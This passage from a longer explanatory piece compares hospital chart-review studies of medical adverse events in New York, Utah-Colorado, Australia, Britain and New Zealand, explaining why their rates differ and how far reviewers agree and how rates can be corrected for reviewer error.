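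The investigators also checked the physicians' work. If a physician found far more or far fewer adverse events than the others, they re-examined that physician's charts. If at least a tenth of the physician's adverse events didn't fit the definition, someone else reviewed all of that physician's charts again. The investigators also read a summary of every adverse event and removed any that didn't meet the definition, which could only lower the count.

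The definition followed Harvard's. Causation and negligence each needed a score of at least 4, but one physician gave the score, whereas Harvard had averaged the scores of two.

The physicians found 587 adverse events, which would be 4.0 percent of the records without weighting. Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, estimated the rate at 2.9 percent of hospital stays in each state, although different physicians had reviewed the two sets of records. They attributed 33 percent of the injuries in Utah and 27 percent in Colorado to negligence. As in New York, operations caused nearly half of the injuries and drugs about a fifth.

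The team did look at preventability when it calculated what the injuries cost. In *Costs of medical injuries in Utah and Colorado*, Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (1999) worked from a smaller count of 459 adverse events and classed 265 of them, or 58 percent, as preventable. That is about twice the share the team attributed to negligence and slightly above the Australian figure.

Studdert and colleagues reported in their paper on malpractice claims that nearly half of the injuries in the Utah and Colorado sample caused only minor disability. About 6.6 percent of adverse events ended in death, compared with 13.6 percent in New York. Care may have been better in Utah and Colorado, or better by 1992. But the investigators had also taught their reviewers not to let an injury's severity influence their judgement of its cause or of negligence. If New York's reviewers had been more inclined to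 blame care when a patient died, this training would explain some of the difference.

### Two hospitals in London

The British study, *Adverse events in British hospitals* (Vincent, Neale and Woloshynowych, 2001), was a pilot to find out whether the method would work in the National Health Service (NHS) and whether a national study would be worth its cost. Three charities and the NHS's London research programme funded it. The researchers reviewed 1,014 records of patients admitted to two London hospitals in 1998, all from general medicine, general surgery, orthopaedics or obstetrics.

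Nurses screened the records against 18 criteria and marked 405 of them, or 40 percent, as positive. One clinician then reviewed each positive record and discussed the difficult ones with colleagues. The definition of an adverse event was almost the same as Harvard's, and the causation score had to be at least 4.

The form was also meant to deal with well-known complications, which clinicians are often reluctant to call adverse events because they expect some to occur. The online supplement to *Adverse events in British hospitals* (2001) explains that the definition required reviewers to include these complications, but that reviewers could then score them low for preventability. A surgeon could therefore record a common complication as an injury without implying that anyone should have prevented it.

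British reviewers judged an injury preventable if ordinary NHS care in 1998 would have avoided it. One example in the supplement is a failure to give preventive antibiotics when the department's protocol called for them. If Mrs Doyle's surgeon had skipped antibiotics that such a protocol required, a British reviewer could have called her abscess preventable without deciding whether the surgeon was negligent.

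The reviewers found that 110 patients, or 10.8 percent, had at least one adverse event. These patients had 119 events between them, and the reviewers judged 48 percent of the events preventable. Two thirds of the injured patients had minimal impairment or recovered within a month. Seven had a permanent impairment, and adverse events contributed to nine deaths.

The rate of adverse events ranged from 4.0 percent of patients in obstetrics to 14.1 percent in general surgery. Reviewers judged about three quarters of the events in general medicine preventable, but only a third of those in orthopaedics. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on the mix of specialties, which did not match that of the NHS as a whole. Even with the right mix, a sample of this size could only place the overall rate between about 9 and 13 percent, before allowing for differences between hospitals. Vincent and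 colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't extrapolate precisely, but they estimated that preventable adverse events cost the NHS around £1 billion a year in extra hospital days, and they recommended a study of at least 20 hospitals.

### New Zealand

New Zealand already had the kind of compensation scheme that the American researchers hoped to introduce, having replaced lawsuits over accidental injury with a public no-fault scheme in the 1970s. The New Zealand study aimed to understand and improve the quality of care in this legal setting, according to COMPASS's *New Zealand Quality of Healthcare Study*, a University of Auckland project page. The Health Research Council of New Zealand funded the study.

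Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues (2002), in *Adverse events in New Zealand public hospitals I*, sampled admissions from 1998 at 13 of the country's 20 general public hospitals with more than 100 beds. They drew 575 admissions from each hospital and got 6,579 usable records. The sampled patients closely resembled hospital patients nationally in age, sex and ethnic group, but their average stay was shorter (5.1 days, compared with 6.9 nationally).

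Four nurses screened the records, and a physician from a small team reviewed each record that screened positive. An expert reviewer stepped in when the nurse and the physician disagreed (Davis, Briant and colleagues, 2021, *New Zealand Quality of Healthcare Study*).

An injury counted as an adverse event only if it resulted in disability, which could include a longer hospital stay. The main paper describes the usual six-point causation scale but doesn't give the cut-off score.

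Davis and colleagues counted injuries in two ways and published a rate for each. Reviewers found 850 admissions with an adverse event, or 12.9 percent, when they included injuries that staff recorded at any time up to the review in 1999 or 2000. The count fell to 735 admissions, or 11.2 percent, when they included only injuries that staff recorded during the index admission. The second method is closer to Harvard's because it leaves out injuries discovered only after the patient went home.

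About 62 percent of the injuries caused disability for less than a month, 10 percent caused permanent disability and 4.5 percent ended in death. The injuries added an average of nine days in hospital, but half added four days or fewer. A fifth of the injuries happened outside public hospitals, most often in a doctor's rooms or the patient's home.

The physicians classed about 35 percent of the adverse events as highly preventable, a smaller share than in Australia or Britain. The team also published a broader figure of over 60 percent for the preventable share of the 735 injuries. In one case, surgeons set a young man's broken wrist with wires and a graft, but ten days later the bone had shifted and he needed another operation. The reviewers counted this as an adverse event because the treatment had failed and he had lost more time to the injury. They scored its preventability low because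 the fracture had been very hard to set and the surgeons had done it well.

### The five studies side by side

Wilson and Van Der Weyden (2005) note in *The safety of Australian healthcare* that researchers in Denmark (2001) and Canada (2004) also used similar methods. Hamilton and colleagues put the Danish rate at about 10 percent. The table compares the four studies described here with Harvard's. The figures for severity, negligence and preventability are percentages of injuries, except for Britain's severity figures, which are percentages of injured patients.

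| | Harvard | Australia | Utah and Colorado | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence on malpractice | Improving care | Retesting Harvard's results; costing no-fault compensation | Pilot for a national study | Measuring and improving care under no-fault law |
| Sponsor | New York State; Robert Wood Johnson Foundation | Federal health department | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation | Three charities; NHS London research programme | Health Research Council |
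| Year of care | 1984 | 1992 | 1992 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Hospitals | 51 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 13 |
| Records | 30,121 | 14,179 | 14,700 | 1,014 | 6,579 |
| Screeners | Nurses and records analysts | Nurses | Nurses | Nurses | Nurses |
| Physicians per positive record | 2, plus a supervisor if they disagreed | 2, plus a third if they disagreed | 1 | 1 | 1, plus an expert if nurse and physician disagreed |
| Result the injury had to have | Longer stay, disability at discharge or death | Longer stay, disability or death | Longer stay or disability at discharge | Longer stay or impairment at discharge | Disability, including a longer stay |
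| Causation threshold | Average of 4 | Not stated in the main paper | 4 | 4 | Not stated in the main paper |
| Main rate | 3.7% | 16.6% | 2.9% | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| Minor or brief disability | 57% (under a month) | 47% (under a month) | 48% (minor) | 66% (minimal, or under a month) | 62% (under a month) |
| Death | 13.6% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 8% | 4.5% |
| Due to negligence | 28% | Not asked | 33% in Utah, 27% in Colorado | Not asked | Not asked |
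| Preventable | Not asked (58% due to errors in management) | 51% | 58% (cost analysis) | 48% | 35% |

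## Why one definition gave rates of 16.6 and 2.9 percent

The Australian and Utah-Colorado teams had good reason to expect similar rates. Both reviewed more than 14,000 patient records from 1992, and both took their forms and their definition of an adverse event from the Harvard study with few changes. Studdert and colleagues, who worked on the American study, had consulted the Australians throughout, but they were still surprised that the Australian rate was 5.7 times their own.

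Critics of the Harvard study were already questioning how reliably its reviewers judged injuries when the discrepancy emerged. Studdert and colleagues acknowledged that if similar methods could give such different rates when another team used them, people had grounds to doubt every study that relied on those methods.

Investigators from both teams therefore reviewed the two studies together in *A comparison of iatrogenic injury studies in Australia and the USA I* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000). ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical care.) They first looked for differences in the rules and recalculated the Australian rate using the American ones. They then compared the remaining injuries to see which kinds the Australians had found more often.

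### Five differences in the rules

The gap arose at both stages of the review. Australian nurses passed 44 percent of records on to the physicians, while American nurses passed on 17 percent in Utah and 20 percent in Colorado. The Australian physicians then found adverse events in 38 percent of the records they received, and the American physicians in about 17 percent. Less selective screening by the Australian nurses would not by itself explain the physicians' higher rate, because it should have sent them more false alarms and so lowered the share they confirmed.

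Thomas and his co-investigators found five differences in the rules that could have contributed to this.

Australian nurses sent physicians any record that documented a link to a previous admission, but American nurses did so only if the earlier admission fell within a time limit that depended on the patient's age. If a man's hernia repair failed after four years and he returned to hospital, an Australian nurse would send on his record, but an American nurse might well leave it out. Nearly a quarter of all the Australian records met the criterion for a related earlier admission, more than met any other criterion, and about a tenth of the injuries in Australia were more than a year old when the index admission began.

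American reviewers counted an injury only if they gave it a causation score of at least 4, meaning that care was more likely than not to have caused it. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008), a review of eight chart-review studies, reports that the Australian study accepted a score of 2. That score meant only slight to modest evidence that care was the cause. Suppose a woman with severe lung disease gets pneumonia three days after a hip operation. The reviewer thinks heavy sedation may have contributed but that her lung disease is the more likely explanation, and gives a 3. The Australian study would count her as injured by care, but the American one would not. The Australian rate could therefore include injuries that reviewers thought disease had probably caused.

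Two physicians reviewed a record in the Australian study, but only one did in the American study. A second reader can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a drip leaks into a boy's arm and burns the skin, keeping him in hospital for two more days, and the only mention of it is a line in the nursing notes. One physician overlooks the line and another sees it. In Australia, both would have read the record and then discussed it with a third physician, who would probably have agreed that the burn was an adverse event. In the American study, the result would have depended on which physician got the record.

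The published Australian figures allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. Both physicians found an adverse event in about 1,450 records, and only one did in another 1,375. A physician working alone would, on average, have found all of the first group and half of the second, or about 2,130 adverse events. That is 15 percent of admissions. Discussing the disagreements raised the rate to 16.6 percent.

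The American team wanted to know the incidence of injuries, or how many new ones arose in a year, so it counted each injury once. The Australian team wanted to know how many admissions were affected by injuries, so it could count the same injury more than once. Suppose a woman has a hip replaced in January, returns in February with an infection in the joint, and needs two more stays in March and May to treat it. The Australian rule would count any of these four stays that the random draw picked, while the American rule would count only the February stay, because the infection came to light then.

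This was probably the most important of the five rules. The Australian team estimated in 1995 that counting injuries Harvard's way would lower its rate from 16.6 to about 13 percent. That drop is more than half the reduction the joint reanalysis later got from all five rules.

The Australian study also counted some types of event that the American study left out. Such a rule can change the rate even if reviewers agree on the facts. For example, if a sterilisation operation fails and the woman later goes into hospital to give birth, one team might count the pregnancy as an injury caused by care, while another might class it as a treatment that didn't work and leave out every such case.

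### How much of the gap the rules explain

When the investigators applied the American rules to the Australian data, the Australian rate fell from 16.6 to 10.6 percent. The comparison used an American rate of 3.2 percent instead of the published 2.9 percent. The higher figure is probably unweighted, since 475 adverse events in 14,700 records is 3.2 percent.

The ratio between the two countries' rates thus fell from 5.7 to 3.3. The rules account for a factor of about 1.7, and the remaining factor of 3.3 must have other causes. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as an equal step, the rules explain 31 percent of the gap. In percentage points they explain nearly half of it, because the difference between the rates shrank from 13.7 points to 7.4. The ratio is the better measure here because most of the rules remove a share of the injuries rather than a fixed number.

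The rules had an even larger effect on deaths. The Australian reviewers originally linked 112 deaths to adverse events, or 0.8 percent of admissions. Under the American rules, the figure was about 0.3 percent, or roughly 40 deaths. The causation threshold may be the main reason, because patients who die in hospital are often so ill that a reviewer would hesitate to give a score of 4. The Australian team estimated 18,000 deaths a year nationally, but applying 0.3 percent to the country's 2.82 million admissions would have given about 8,500.

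### The serious injuries matched

The investigators next took the 1,499 Australian and 475 American adverse events that remained under the common rules and sorted them into 98 categories. They also compared how badly the patients had been hurt. The table gives the results per 1,000 admissions. (The rows don't add up exactly to the totals.)

| Outcome | Australia | Utah and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
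| Death | 3 | 3 |
| Major disability | 17 | 17 |
| Minor disability | 84 | 13 |
| All adverse events | 106 | 32 |

In both countries, about 2 percent of admissions involved an injury that killed the patient or caused major disability. Minor injuries accounted for almost all of the remaining gap and were more than six times as common in the Australian results.

The categories showed a similar split. In 38 of them, there was no statistically significant difference between the countries' rates. These categories contained 67 percent of the American injuries but only 28 percent of the Australian ones. In another 33, the Australian rate was about seven times as high. Those contained 31 percent of the American injuries and 69 percent of the Australian ones.

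The match in the 38 categories is less close than it sounds. They contained about 320 American injuries, an average of eight or nine each, so a category could have twice as many injuries in one country without the difference being statistically significant. Together, the categories covered about 3.0 percent of Australian admissions and 2.2 percent of American ones. The comparison by severity is stronger evidence because it divides the injuries into fewer groups.

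Reviewers might differ most over minor harm, such as wound infections, pressure sores and delays in treatment. Suppose a patient's wound becomes red and starts to weep after bowel surgery, and he stays in hospital for two extra days of antibiotics. One physician records an adverse event, but another doesn't, because he has seen hundreds of such wounds and thinks of them as part of bowel surgery.

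A pressure sore can look like a result of the patient's frailty. In one of the Australian study's published cases, an 87-year-old woman had surgery for a broken hip, and five days later staff noticed ulcers on both her heels. Her record showed no sign that anyone had tried to relieve the pressure, and she spent 39 days in hospital. The Australian reviewers called this a highly preventable adverse event. A physician looking mainly for malpractice might have paid less attention to the ulcers.

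Delays are harder still, because the reviewer has to notice that something didn't happen on time. If a patient waits two days for a scan and goes home two days late, the record may contain nothing unusual except the dates. The Australian reviewers attributed 52 percent of their adverse events to errors of omission, such as a missed test or a late treatment, and 27 percent to errors of commission. By contrast, few reviewers would overlook a death or a perforated bowel, whatever they thought the study was for.

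### Was Australian care worse?

Australian hospitals were probably not three times as dangerous across the board, although that would be the simplest explanation for the remaining gap. If they had been, they should also have caused more deaths and serious disabilities, and the reviewers found no such excess. With about 40 deaths in each country, chance could hide a death rate up to about 50 percent higher in Australia, and for major disability it could hide a difference of about 20 percent. Differences between hospitals would widen both margins somewhat, but both are far smaller than a threefold difference.

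Australian hospitals could still have been worse at preventing minor harm in particular. For example, poor nursing might cause many pressure sores but few deaths. The investigators searched the literature for signs that the quality of care differed and found nothing definitive, so a modest difference remains possible.

The two groups of patients were fairly similar, and the difference in their ages can't explain much of the gap. The Australian patients were about 44 years old on average, compared with 39 for the American patients, and older patients suffer more injuries. But even among Australian patients under 30, more than 10 percent of admissions involved an adverse event under the original rules, so the gap was already wide among the young.

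### Earlier discharge and fuller records

Hospitals in the two countries may also have differed in when they admitted patients and when they sent them home. Suppose two women have the same gallbladder operation, and each gets a mild wound infection on the fifth day. The American went home on the second day, so her family doctor treats the infection. The Australian is still in hospital, where a nurse writes it down and she stays a little longer. Only the Australian's hospital record shows an injury, though the surgeons did equally well. Reviewers will also find more injuries at a hospital that readily admits people with minor complications, because those complications then appear in its records.

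The investigators thought this had contributed, and it fits the pattern of severity well, because a patient with a life-threatening complication ends up in hospital in either country.

The timing of the injuries gives this explanation less support. If long stays had caused most of the extra Australian injuries, an unusually large share of them should have happened and been discovered during the same stay. After adjusting for the counting rule, the Australian team found that the share was about half in both its own study and Harvard's. But admitting patients readily would have lowered the share, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

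Fuller Australian records are another possible explanation, since reviewers can find only what staff have written down. In the Australian study, reviewers found adverse events in 18.4 percent of admissions with complete records, but in only 11.5 percent of those whose records lacked four of the standard components, such as progress notes or a discharge summary. Even the lower rate is about four times the American one. American records would have to have been very incomplete for missing documents to explain the gap, though staff can also fill in every form and still leave out what went wrong.

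Fear of lawsuits might make clinicians less candid in medical records. Davis, in *Acknowledgement of “no fault” medical injury*, a study of New Zealand hospital records, suggests that the threat of litigation may have inhibited frank discussion in the countries where researchers had previously measured adverse events. If candour were the main influence on the rates, New Zealand, with its no-fault compensation scheme, should have had a higher rate than Australia, where patients could still sue. New Zealand's rate was lower, at 12.9 percent, although its reviewers used the same low causation threshold as Australia's.

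### What the reviewers thought the study was for

The American physicians were working on a study of malpractice and compensation, while the Australians were measuring the total burden of injury so that hospitals could reduce it. In 1995 the Australian team suggested that these aims might give reviewers different incentives to report adverse events. After the reanalysis, the joint team came to a similar view, proposing that the American reviewers had left out many minor problems that the Australians would have recorded.

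Hardly anyone would sue over a mild wound infection, so a physician thinking about lawsuits has little reason to record one. A physician thinking about the burden on hospitals has good reason to, because minor injuries take up many beds. In Australia, injuries that caused only temporary disability accounted for 64 percent of the extra days patients spent in hospital. The investigators concluded that each group's bias suited the aims of its study. Missing minor injuries matters less to a state planning a compensation scheme than to a health department trying to free up beds.

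The American investigators' final check, which could only remove adverse events, may have strengthened the effect. The recalculated rates don't adjust for this check because it was not one of the five differences in the rules.

Shared training and a shared purpose may also explain why the American studies agreed. Studdert and colleagues were struck that Utah and Colorado both had rates of 2.9 percent, although separate groups of physicians had reviewed the records. That figure did not differ significantly from New York's 3.7 percent, which they took as support for the Harvard result. But the same two investigators had trained the physicians in Utah and Colorado, and the reviewers in all three states were working on malpractice studies. If that purpose made them pass over minor injuries, it would have done so in all three states, and the rates would have agreed anyway.

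The two studies' different rules account for about a third of the gap. The joint team suggested that the studies' purposes affected the reviewers, but only as a hypothesis, alongside differences in admission and discharge. Davis and colleagues, who ran the New Zealand study, therefore go further than the evidence when they describe purpose as the main explanation and the differences in method as slight.

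Still, the results favour these two explanations over worse care. Both predict similar rates of serious injury but different rates of minor injury, so the pattern of severity can't show which mattered more. Nor can it rule out that Australian hospitals really did cause more minor harm. A direct test would have been to have American physicians read Australian charts and Australian physicians read American ones, or to give the same charts to two groups of physicians and tell each group that the study had a different purpose. The reanalysis instead used existing judgements by reviewers who had read only their own country's records.

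### Where Britain and New Zealand fit

The British rate of 10.8 percent and the New Zealand rate of 12.9 percent lie between the other two. The table compares all four studies on five points. The causation thresholds come from de Vries and colleagues, and the last row is calculated from the numbers of deaths and records in their review.

| | Utah and Colorado | Britain | New Zealand | Australia |
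|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to earlier admissions | Within a time limit that depended on age | Unclear | Unplanned earlier admissions; time limit unclear | Any documented link |
| Lowest causation score that counted | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Physicians per record | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Which events counted | One year's incidence | Unclear | All those found up to the review, or only those recorded during the stay | All those linked to the stay |
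| Types of event | Fewer than in Australia | Expected complications included; four specialties only | Events outside hospital included | More than in Utah and Colorado |
| Rate | 2.9% | 10.8% | 12.9% or 11.2% | 16.6% |
| Deaths linked to adverse events, as a share of records | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Like the American study, the British one used the strict causation threshold and a single reviewer, but it found injuries in more than three times the share of patients. Its rate is almost the same as Australia's recalculated rate, so the gap is harder to attribute to something peculiar to Australian hospitals. The result also fits the idea that reviewers find more injuries when a study is about the quality of care. But the British study covered only two hospitals and four specialties, and it left out some patients who are rarely injured, such as healthy newborns. A sample more like the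 American one would probably have produced a lower rate.

The New Zealand study used the low Australian causation threshold, but only one physician reviewed each record. Its lower rate of 11.2 percent already excludes injuries that staff recorded only after the index admission, and the stricter American threshold would reduce it further. Davis and colleagues also report that only 6.3 percent of admissions involved a preventable adverse event that happened in a hospital, so the same 6,579 records can give a rate of 13 percent or 6 percent, depending on which events are counted.

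A count of serious injuries depends on which patients the researchers include and how sure the reviewers have to be, though serious injuries may be easier to recognise than minor ones. Australia and the United States had similar death rates only after the investigators applied the same rules to both studies. In the published results, shown in the last row of the table, the share of records with a death linked to care varies about fourfold across these countries, nearly as much as the overall rate does. The Canadian study of 2004 had an even higher share, 1.2 percent, partly because it left out children and women giving birth, who seldom die in hospital.

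Later researchers have continued to vary the rules. *The occurrence, types, consequences and preventability of in-hospital adverse events*, a review of 25 studies that used versions of the Harvard method, gave medians and ranges but did not pool the rates in a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in their settings, screening criteria, numbers of reviewers and treatment of injuries from before the index admission. De Vries and colleagues also reported a median, 9.2 percent across the eight studies they reviewed, and concluded that adverse events affect nearly one in ten hospital patients. But researchers had measured those rates in different ways, and a different mix of studies would have changed the median.

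## What chart review misses and how far its reviewers agree

The Harvard study counted Mrs Doyle's abscess because staff wrote it down, hospital infection is one of the 18 screening criteria, and the supervising physician blamed the operation rather than her diabetes. If any of these had not been true, the study would have counted her as uninjured. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and blame care for harm the disease caused. Two studies with identical rules would still get different rates if their reviewers made these mistakes in different proportions.

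### Where injuries drop out

Charts don't record all harm. Suppose an elderly man becomes confused after taking a sleeping pill and goes home two days late. If nobody on the ward connects the confusion with the pill, the chart will record the confusion but not its cause, and reviewers will have little chance of working it out. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, point out that researchers who watch care directly have consistently found more adverse events than those who read records.

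Chart review is especially likely to miss mistakes made outside the hospital. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (2005), a critique of how people had used the study in the malpractice debate, quotes a warning about this from the Harvard team's report to New York. If a doctor ignores a lump for a year, the hospital chart may show only a patient with advanced cancer who received excellent treatment.

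Other injuries are in the chart but match no screening criterion. If one in a hundred of the 22,378 New York records that matched no criterion contained an injury, the study missed about 224 injuries, and the rate in the sample should have been 4.5 percent instead of 3.8 percent.

The 47 malpractice claims in the Harvard sample give some idea of what the two stages filtered out. According to the critique, screeners marked 12 of the 47 records as negative, so none of the study's physicians looked at them. Physicians found no injury from care in another 14, and seven of those 14 claims alleged a failure to diagnose. A claim doesn't prove an injury, so many of these decisions may have been right.

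Finally, a physician can read about an injury and not count it, either because they attribute it to the disease or because they overlook it. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, had two teams review the same 350 orthopaedic admissions at a Swedish hospital. One team missed 43 adverse events that the other had found. Its physicians accepted 38 of these when the researchers showed them the events, so most of the misses were oversights rather than disagreements. Many involved minor harm, such as a drip that leaked into the tissue or a patient who couldn't pass urine after surgery.

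### What Harvard's 89 percent measures

Brennan and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 89 percent, meaning that their analysts spotted 89 percent of the records that met a screening criterion. The figure doesn't show what share of injuries the screening caught, because the supervisors who rechecked 1 percent of the records used blank copies of the same form. A supervisor could catch a criterion the analyst had overlooked, such as a transfer to intensive care, but if a patient's injury matched none of the criteria, both would mark the record as negative and the result would count as a success.

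The figure is also imprecise. One percent of the records is about 300, and perhaps 80 of those met a criterion, so the true value could plausibly be from about 82 to 96 percent. If the analysts missed injuries as often as they missed criteria, correcting for the missed injuries would raise the statewide rate from 3.7 to about 4.2 percent. They probably missed injuries less often than that, because a serious injury tends to leave several signs in a chart and an analyst needs to notice only one.

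Reviewers can find the injuries that the criteria miss only by checking negative records without relying on the criteria. Unbeck and colleagues had physicians check every tenth negative record, and the team using the Harvard method found no further injuries. But that team checked only about 24 records, and finding no injuries in a sample that small is compatible with injuries in as many as 12 percent of negative records.

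Other studies using Harvard's criteria have reported similar or lower sensitivities. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, list sensitivities of 86 and 89 percent for two reviewers in Japan and 74 percent for a much larger Spanish study. They also give a specificity of 11.5 percent for the Harvard method, where specificity is the share of uninjured patients whom a screen or reviewer correctly clears. That figure comes from the Spanish study alone and can't apply to screening a whole hospital population, since the New York analysts cleared about three quarters of all their records.

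### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers have no definitive answers against which to check the physicians' judgements, so they test whether a second group of physicians reaches the same conclusions. At two of the New York hospitals, a second team reviewed all the records that had screened positive.

| | Team B: no adverse event | Team B: adverse event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: no adverse event | 249 | 21 | 270 |
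| Team A: adverse event | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Total | 262 | 56 | 318 |

The teams agreed on 284 of the 318 records, or 89 percent. But most of these patients had no adverse event, so two teams who picked records at random would also have agreed most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Team A found no adverse event in 84.9 percent of the records, and Team B found none in 82.4 percent. If their findings had been unrelated, both teams would have found no adverse event in 70.0 percent of the records (84.9 percent of 82.4 percent) and both would have found one in 2.7 percent (15.1 percent of 17.6 percent), so they would have agreed on about 72.6 percent by chance. They actually agreed on 89.3 percent. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the teams achieved, is therefore (89.3 − 72.6) / (100 − 72.6),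 or 0.61.

For negligence, the teams agreed on 93 percent of the records, but kappa was only 0.24. Team A found negligence in 13 records and Team B in 16, so they would have agreed on about 91.3 percent by chance. Their actual agreement was 2.1 points above chance, out of a possible 8.7. Of the 25 records in which at least one team found negligence, both teams found it in only 4.

*Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* objects to the 93 percent for a related reason. Reviewers considered negligence only if they had first found an injury, so most of that agreement came from records where they never considered it. The critique puts agreement at 73 percent among the remaining records, which it counts as 79. The table above gives only 69 (35 + 21 + 13), which would make the agreement 70 percent.

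In Australia, Wilson and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.55 for whether an adverse event had occurred. In Utah and Colorado it was about 0.40.

Kappa depends on how common the events are as well as how well the reviewers perform, so small differences between studies may mean little. In New York, both teams found an adverse event in 35 of the 69 records where at least one did. In Australia, both physicians found one in about 1,450 of 2,825 such records. Both shares are 51 percent, even though Australia had the lower kappa. In the remaining records, one side missed the event or disagreed.

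### When more physicians read the same charts

Harvard's agreement figure of 0.61 came from only two teams, as Brennan and colleagues acknowledged. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio, Weaver and colleagues, 1996) tested agreement much more broadly, comparing 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians from the main study. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases, but in 971 they disagreed in the extreme about whether one had occurred.

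The Harvard study's final count was 1,278 adverse events, so roughly 500 must have come from records in which at most one of the first two physicians found an adverse event. The count depended heavily on how the study settled disagreements.

Physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about injuries from a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment. An infected wound is visible and can be dated, but a reviewer deciding whether an earlier scan would have changed the outcome has to imagine care that didn't happen. Physicians who had reviewed more records tended to agree more.

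The physicians also differed in how readily they found injuries. Their rates of finding at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9 to 43.7 percent, after adjustment for the different records they had read. *Adverse Statistical Events in the Study of Adverse Medical Events*, a draft conference paper (Localio, Berlin and Mulrow, 2001), gives some of the individual figures. One physician had an adjusted rate of 12 percent over 442 records and another had 29 percent over 1,147, a difference too large to be due to chance with that many records.

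Reviewers can disagree about individual patients and still get the overall rate right. In an example from Localio and colleagues, the true rate is 5 percent and a team also finds adverse events in 5 percent of cases, though not always the right ones. Its misses and false positives cancel out, so the estimate is unbiased. But if reviewers' rates vary fourfold, the result depends on who does the reviewing. A reported rate of 3 percent might have been 1.5 percent with one set of reviewers and 6 percent with another.

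Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) tested the Utah and Colorado method by having 500 records reviewed three times. Agreement between reviewers (kappa) was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent ones. The estimated rate varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. Thomas told the newsletter that published *Wrong-patient errors are underreported* (2002) that physicians drew the wrong conclusions from charts about a third of the time. But the study could show only that reviewers disagreed, because it had no independent record of what had happened to the patients.

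### Whether a second reader or a discussion helps

A second reader helps if the two readers make different mistakes. If one reader's judgements have a reliability of r, the average of k independent readers' judgements has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If we use kappa as a rough stand-in for r, a reliability of 0.40 for one reader would rise to about 0.57 with a second reader and 0.67 with a third. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, also favoured combining several physicians' ratings over relying on one.

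But researchers still have to choose a rule for combining the reviewers' answers, and the choice changes the rate. In the 318 New York records above, Team A found adverse events in 15 percent and Team B in 18 percent. The rate would be 11 percent if a case counted only when both teams found it, and 22 percent if one team's finding were enough. Adding a reviewer makes the rate more repeatable under a given rule but doesn't show which rule is right.

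The evidence seems contradictory on whether discussion between reviewers improves their agreement. Localio and colleagues cite a study of anaesthesia errors in which a measure of agreement similar to kappa rose from about 0.1 before discussion to more than 0.7 afterwards. The 2005 critique cites another study which, according to its title, found that discussion does not improve reliability.

Two physicians who discuss a case will often settle on one answer, but another two might settle on a different one. If one physician is senior or more stubborn, the discussion may only lead the other to adopt that physician's opinion. The useful test is whether separate groups reach the same conclusion after their own discussions. Discussion can still alert a reviewer to a line they overlooked in the nursing notes, and the Swedish physicians accepted 38 of 43 missed events, which suggests that this helps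 considerably.

### Correcting a rate for mistakes

If researchers know how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, they can correct the rate. The observed rate consists of the injuries that reviewers correctly find plus the uninjured patients whom they wrongly count:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

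Suppose reviewers find 80 percent of injuries and correctly clear 98 percent of uninjured patients. The table shows what they would report for 10,000 patients at different true injury rates.

| True rate | Injuries found | Injuries missed | False positives | Observed rate | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 160 | 17.6% | 9% |
| 4% | 320 | 80 | 192 | 5.1% | 38% |
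| 0.4% | 32 | 8 | 199 | 2.3% | 86% |
| 0.04% | 3 | 1 | 200 | 2.0% | 98% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but they report too few injuries when injuries are common and far too many when injuries are rare. The overcount happens because almost all patients are then uninjured, and the reviewers wrongly count 2 percent of uninjured patients as injured. These reviewers would never report a rate below about 2 percent, however safe the hospital became.

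The correction works only if researchers know the specificity very accurately. In the 4 percent row, the formula turns the observed 5.1 percent back into 4 percent. If the researchers wrongly believed the specificity was 97 or 99 percent, they would get 2.8 or 5.2 percent, respectively. A ten-point error in the sensitivity matters less and would give 3.5 or 4.6 percent, depending on its direction.

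The two-stage design limits how much false positives can inflate the injury rate. The New York physicians read only the quarter of records that the first stage passed on to them. If they wrongly found an injury in 5 percent of the uninjured patients whose charts they read, the error would affect only about 1 percent of all uninjured patients.

### Did Harvard check only the positive findings?

According to the 2005 critique, the Harvard team scrutinised positive findings more closely than negative ones. Outside the 1 percent test, a second person looked at a screener's decision only if the record went on to the physicians. On the form, physicians rated their confidence that care had caused an injury, but not their confidence that it hadn't. The form also included a prompt to reconsider a finding of negligence, but not a finding that care had been acceptable. A physician who had carefully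 ruled out an injury would fill in the form the same way as one who had skimmed the chart and found no injury.

This asymmetry could lower the count, because a second look at a positive finding can only remove it. The Harvard procedure did give some negative opinions a second look, because supervising physicians settled disagreements when one physician found an adverse event and the other did not. It had no such check for injuries that both physicians missed.

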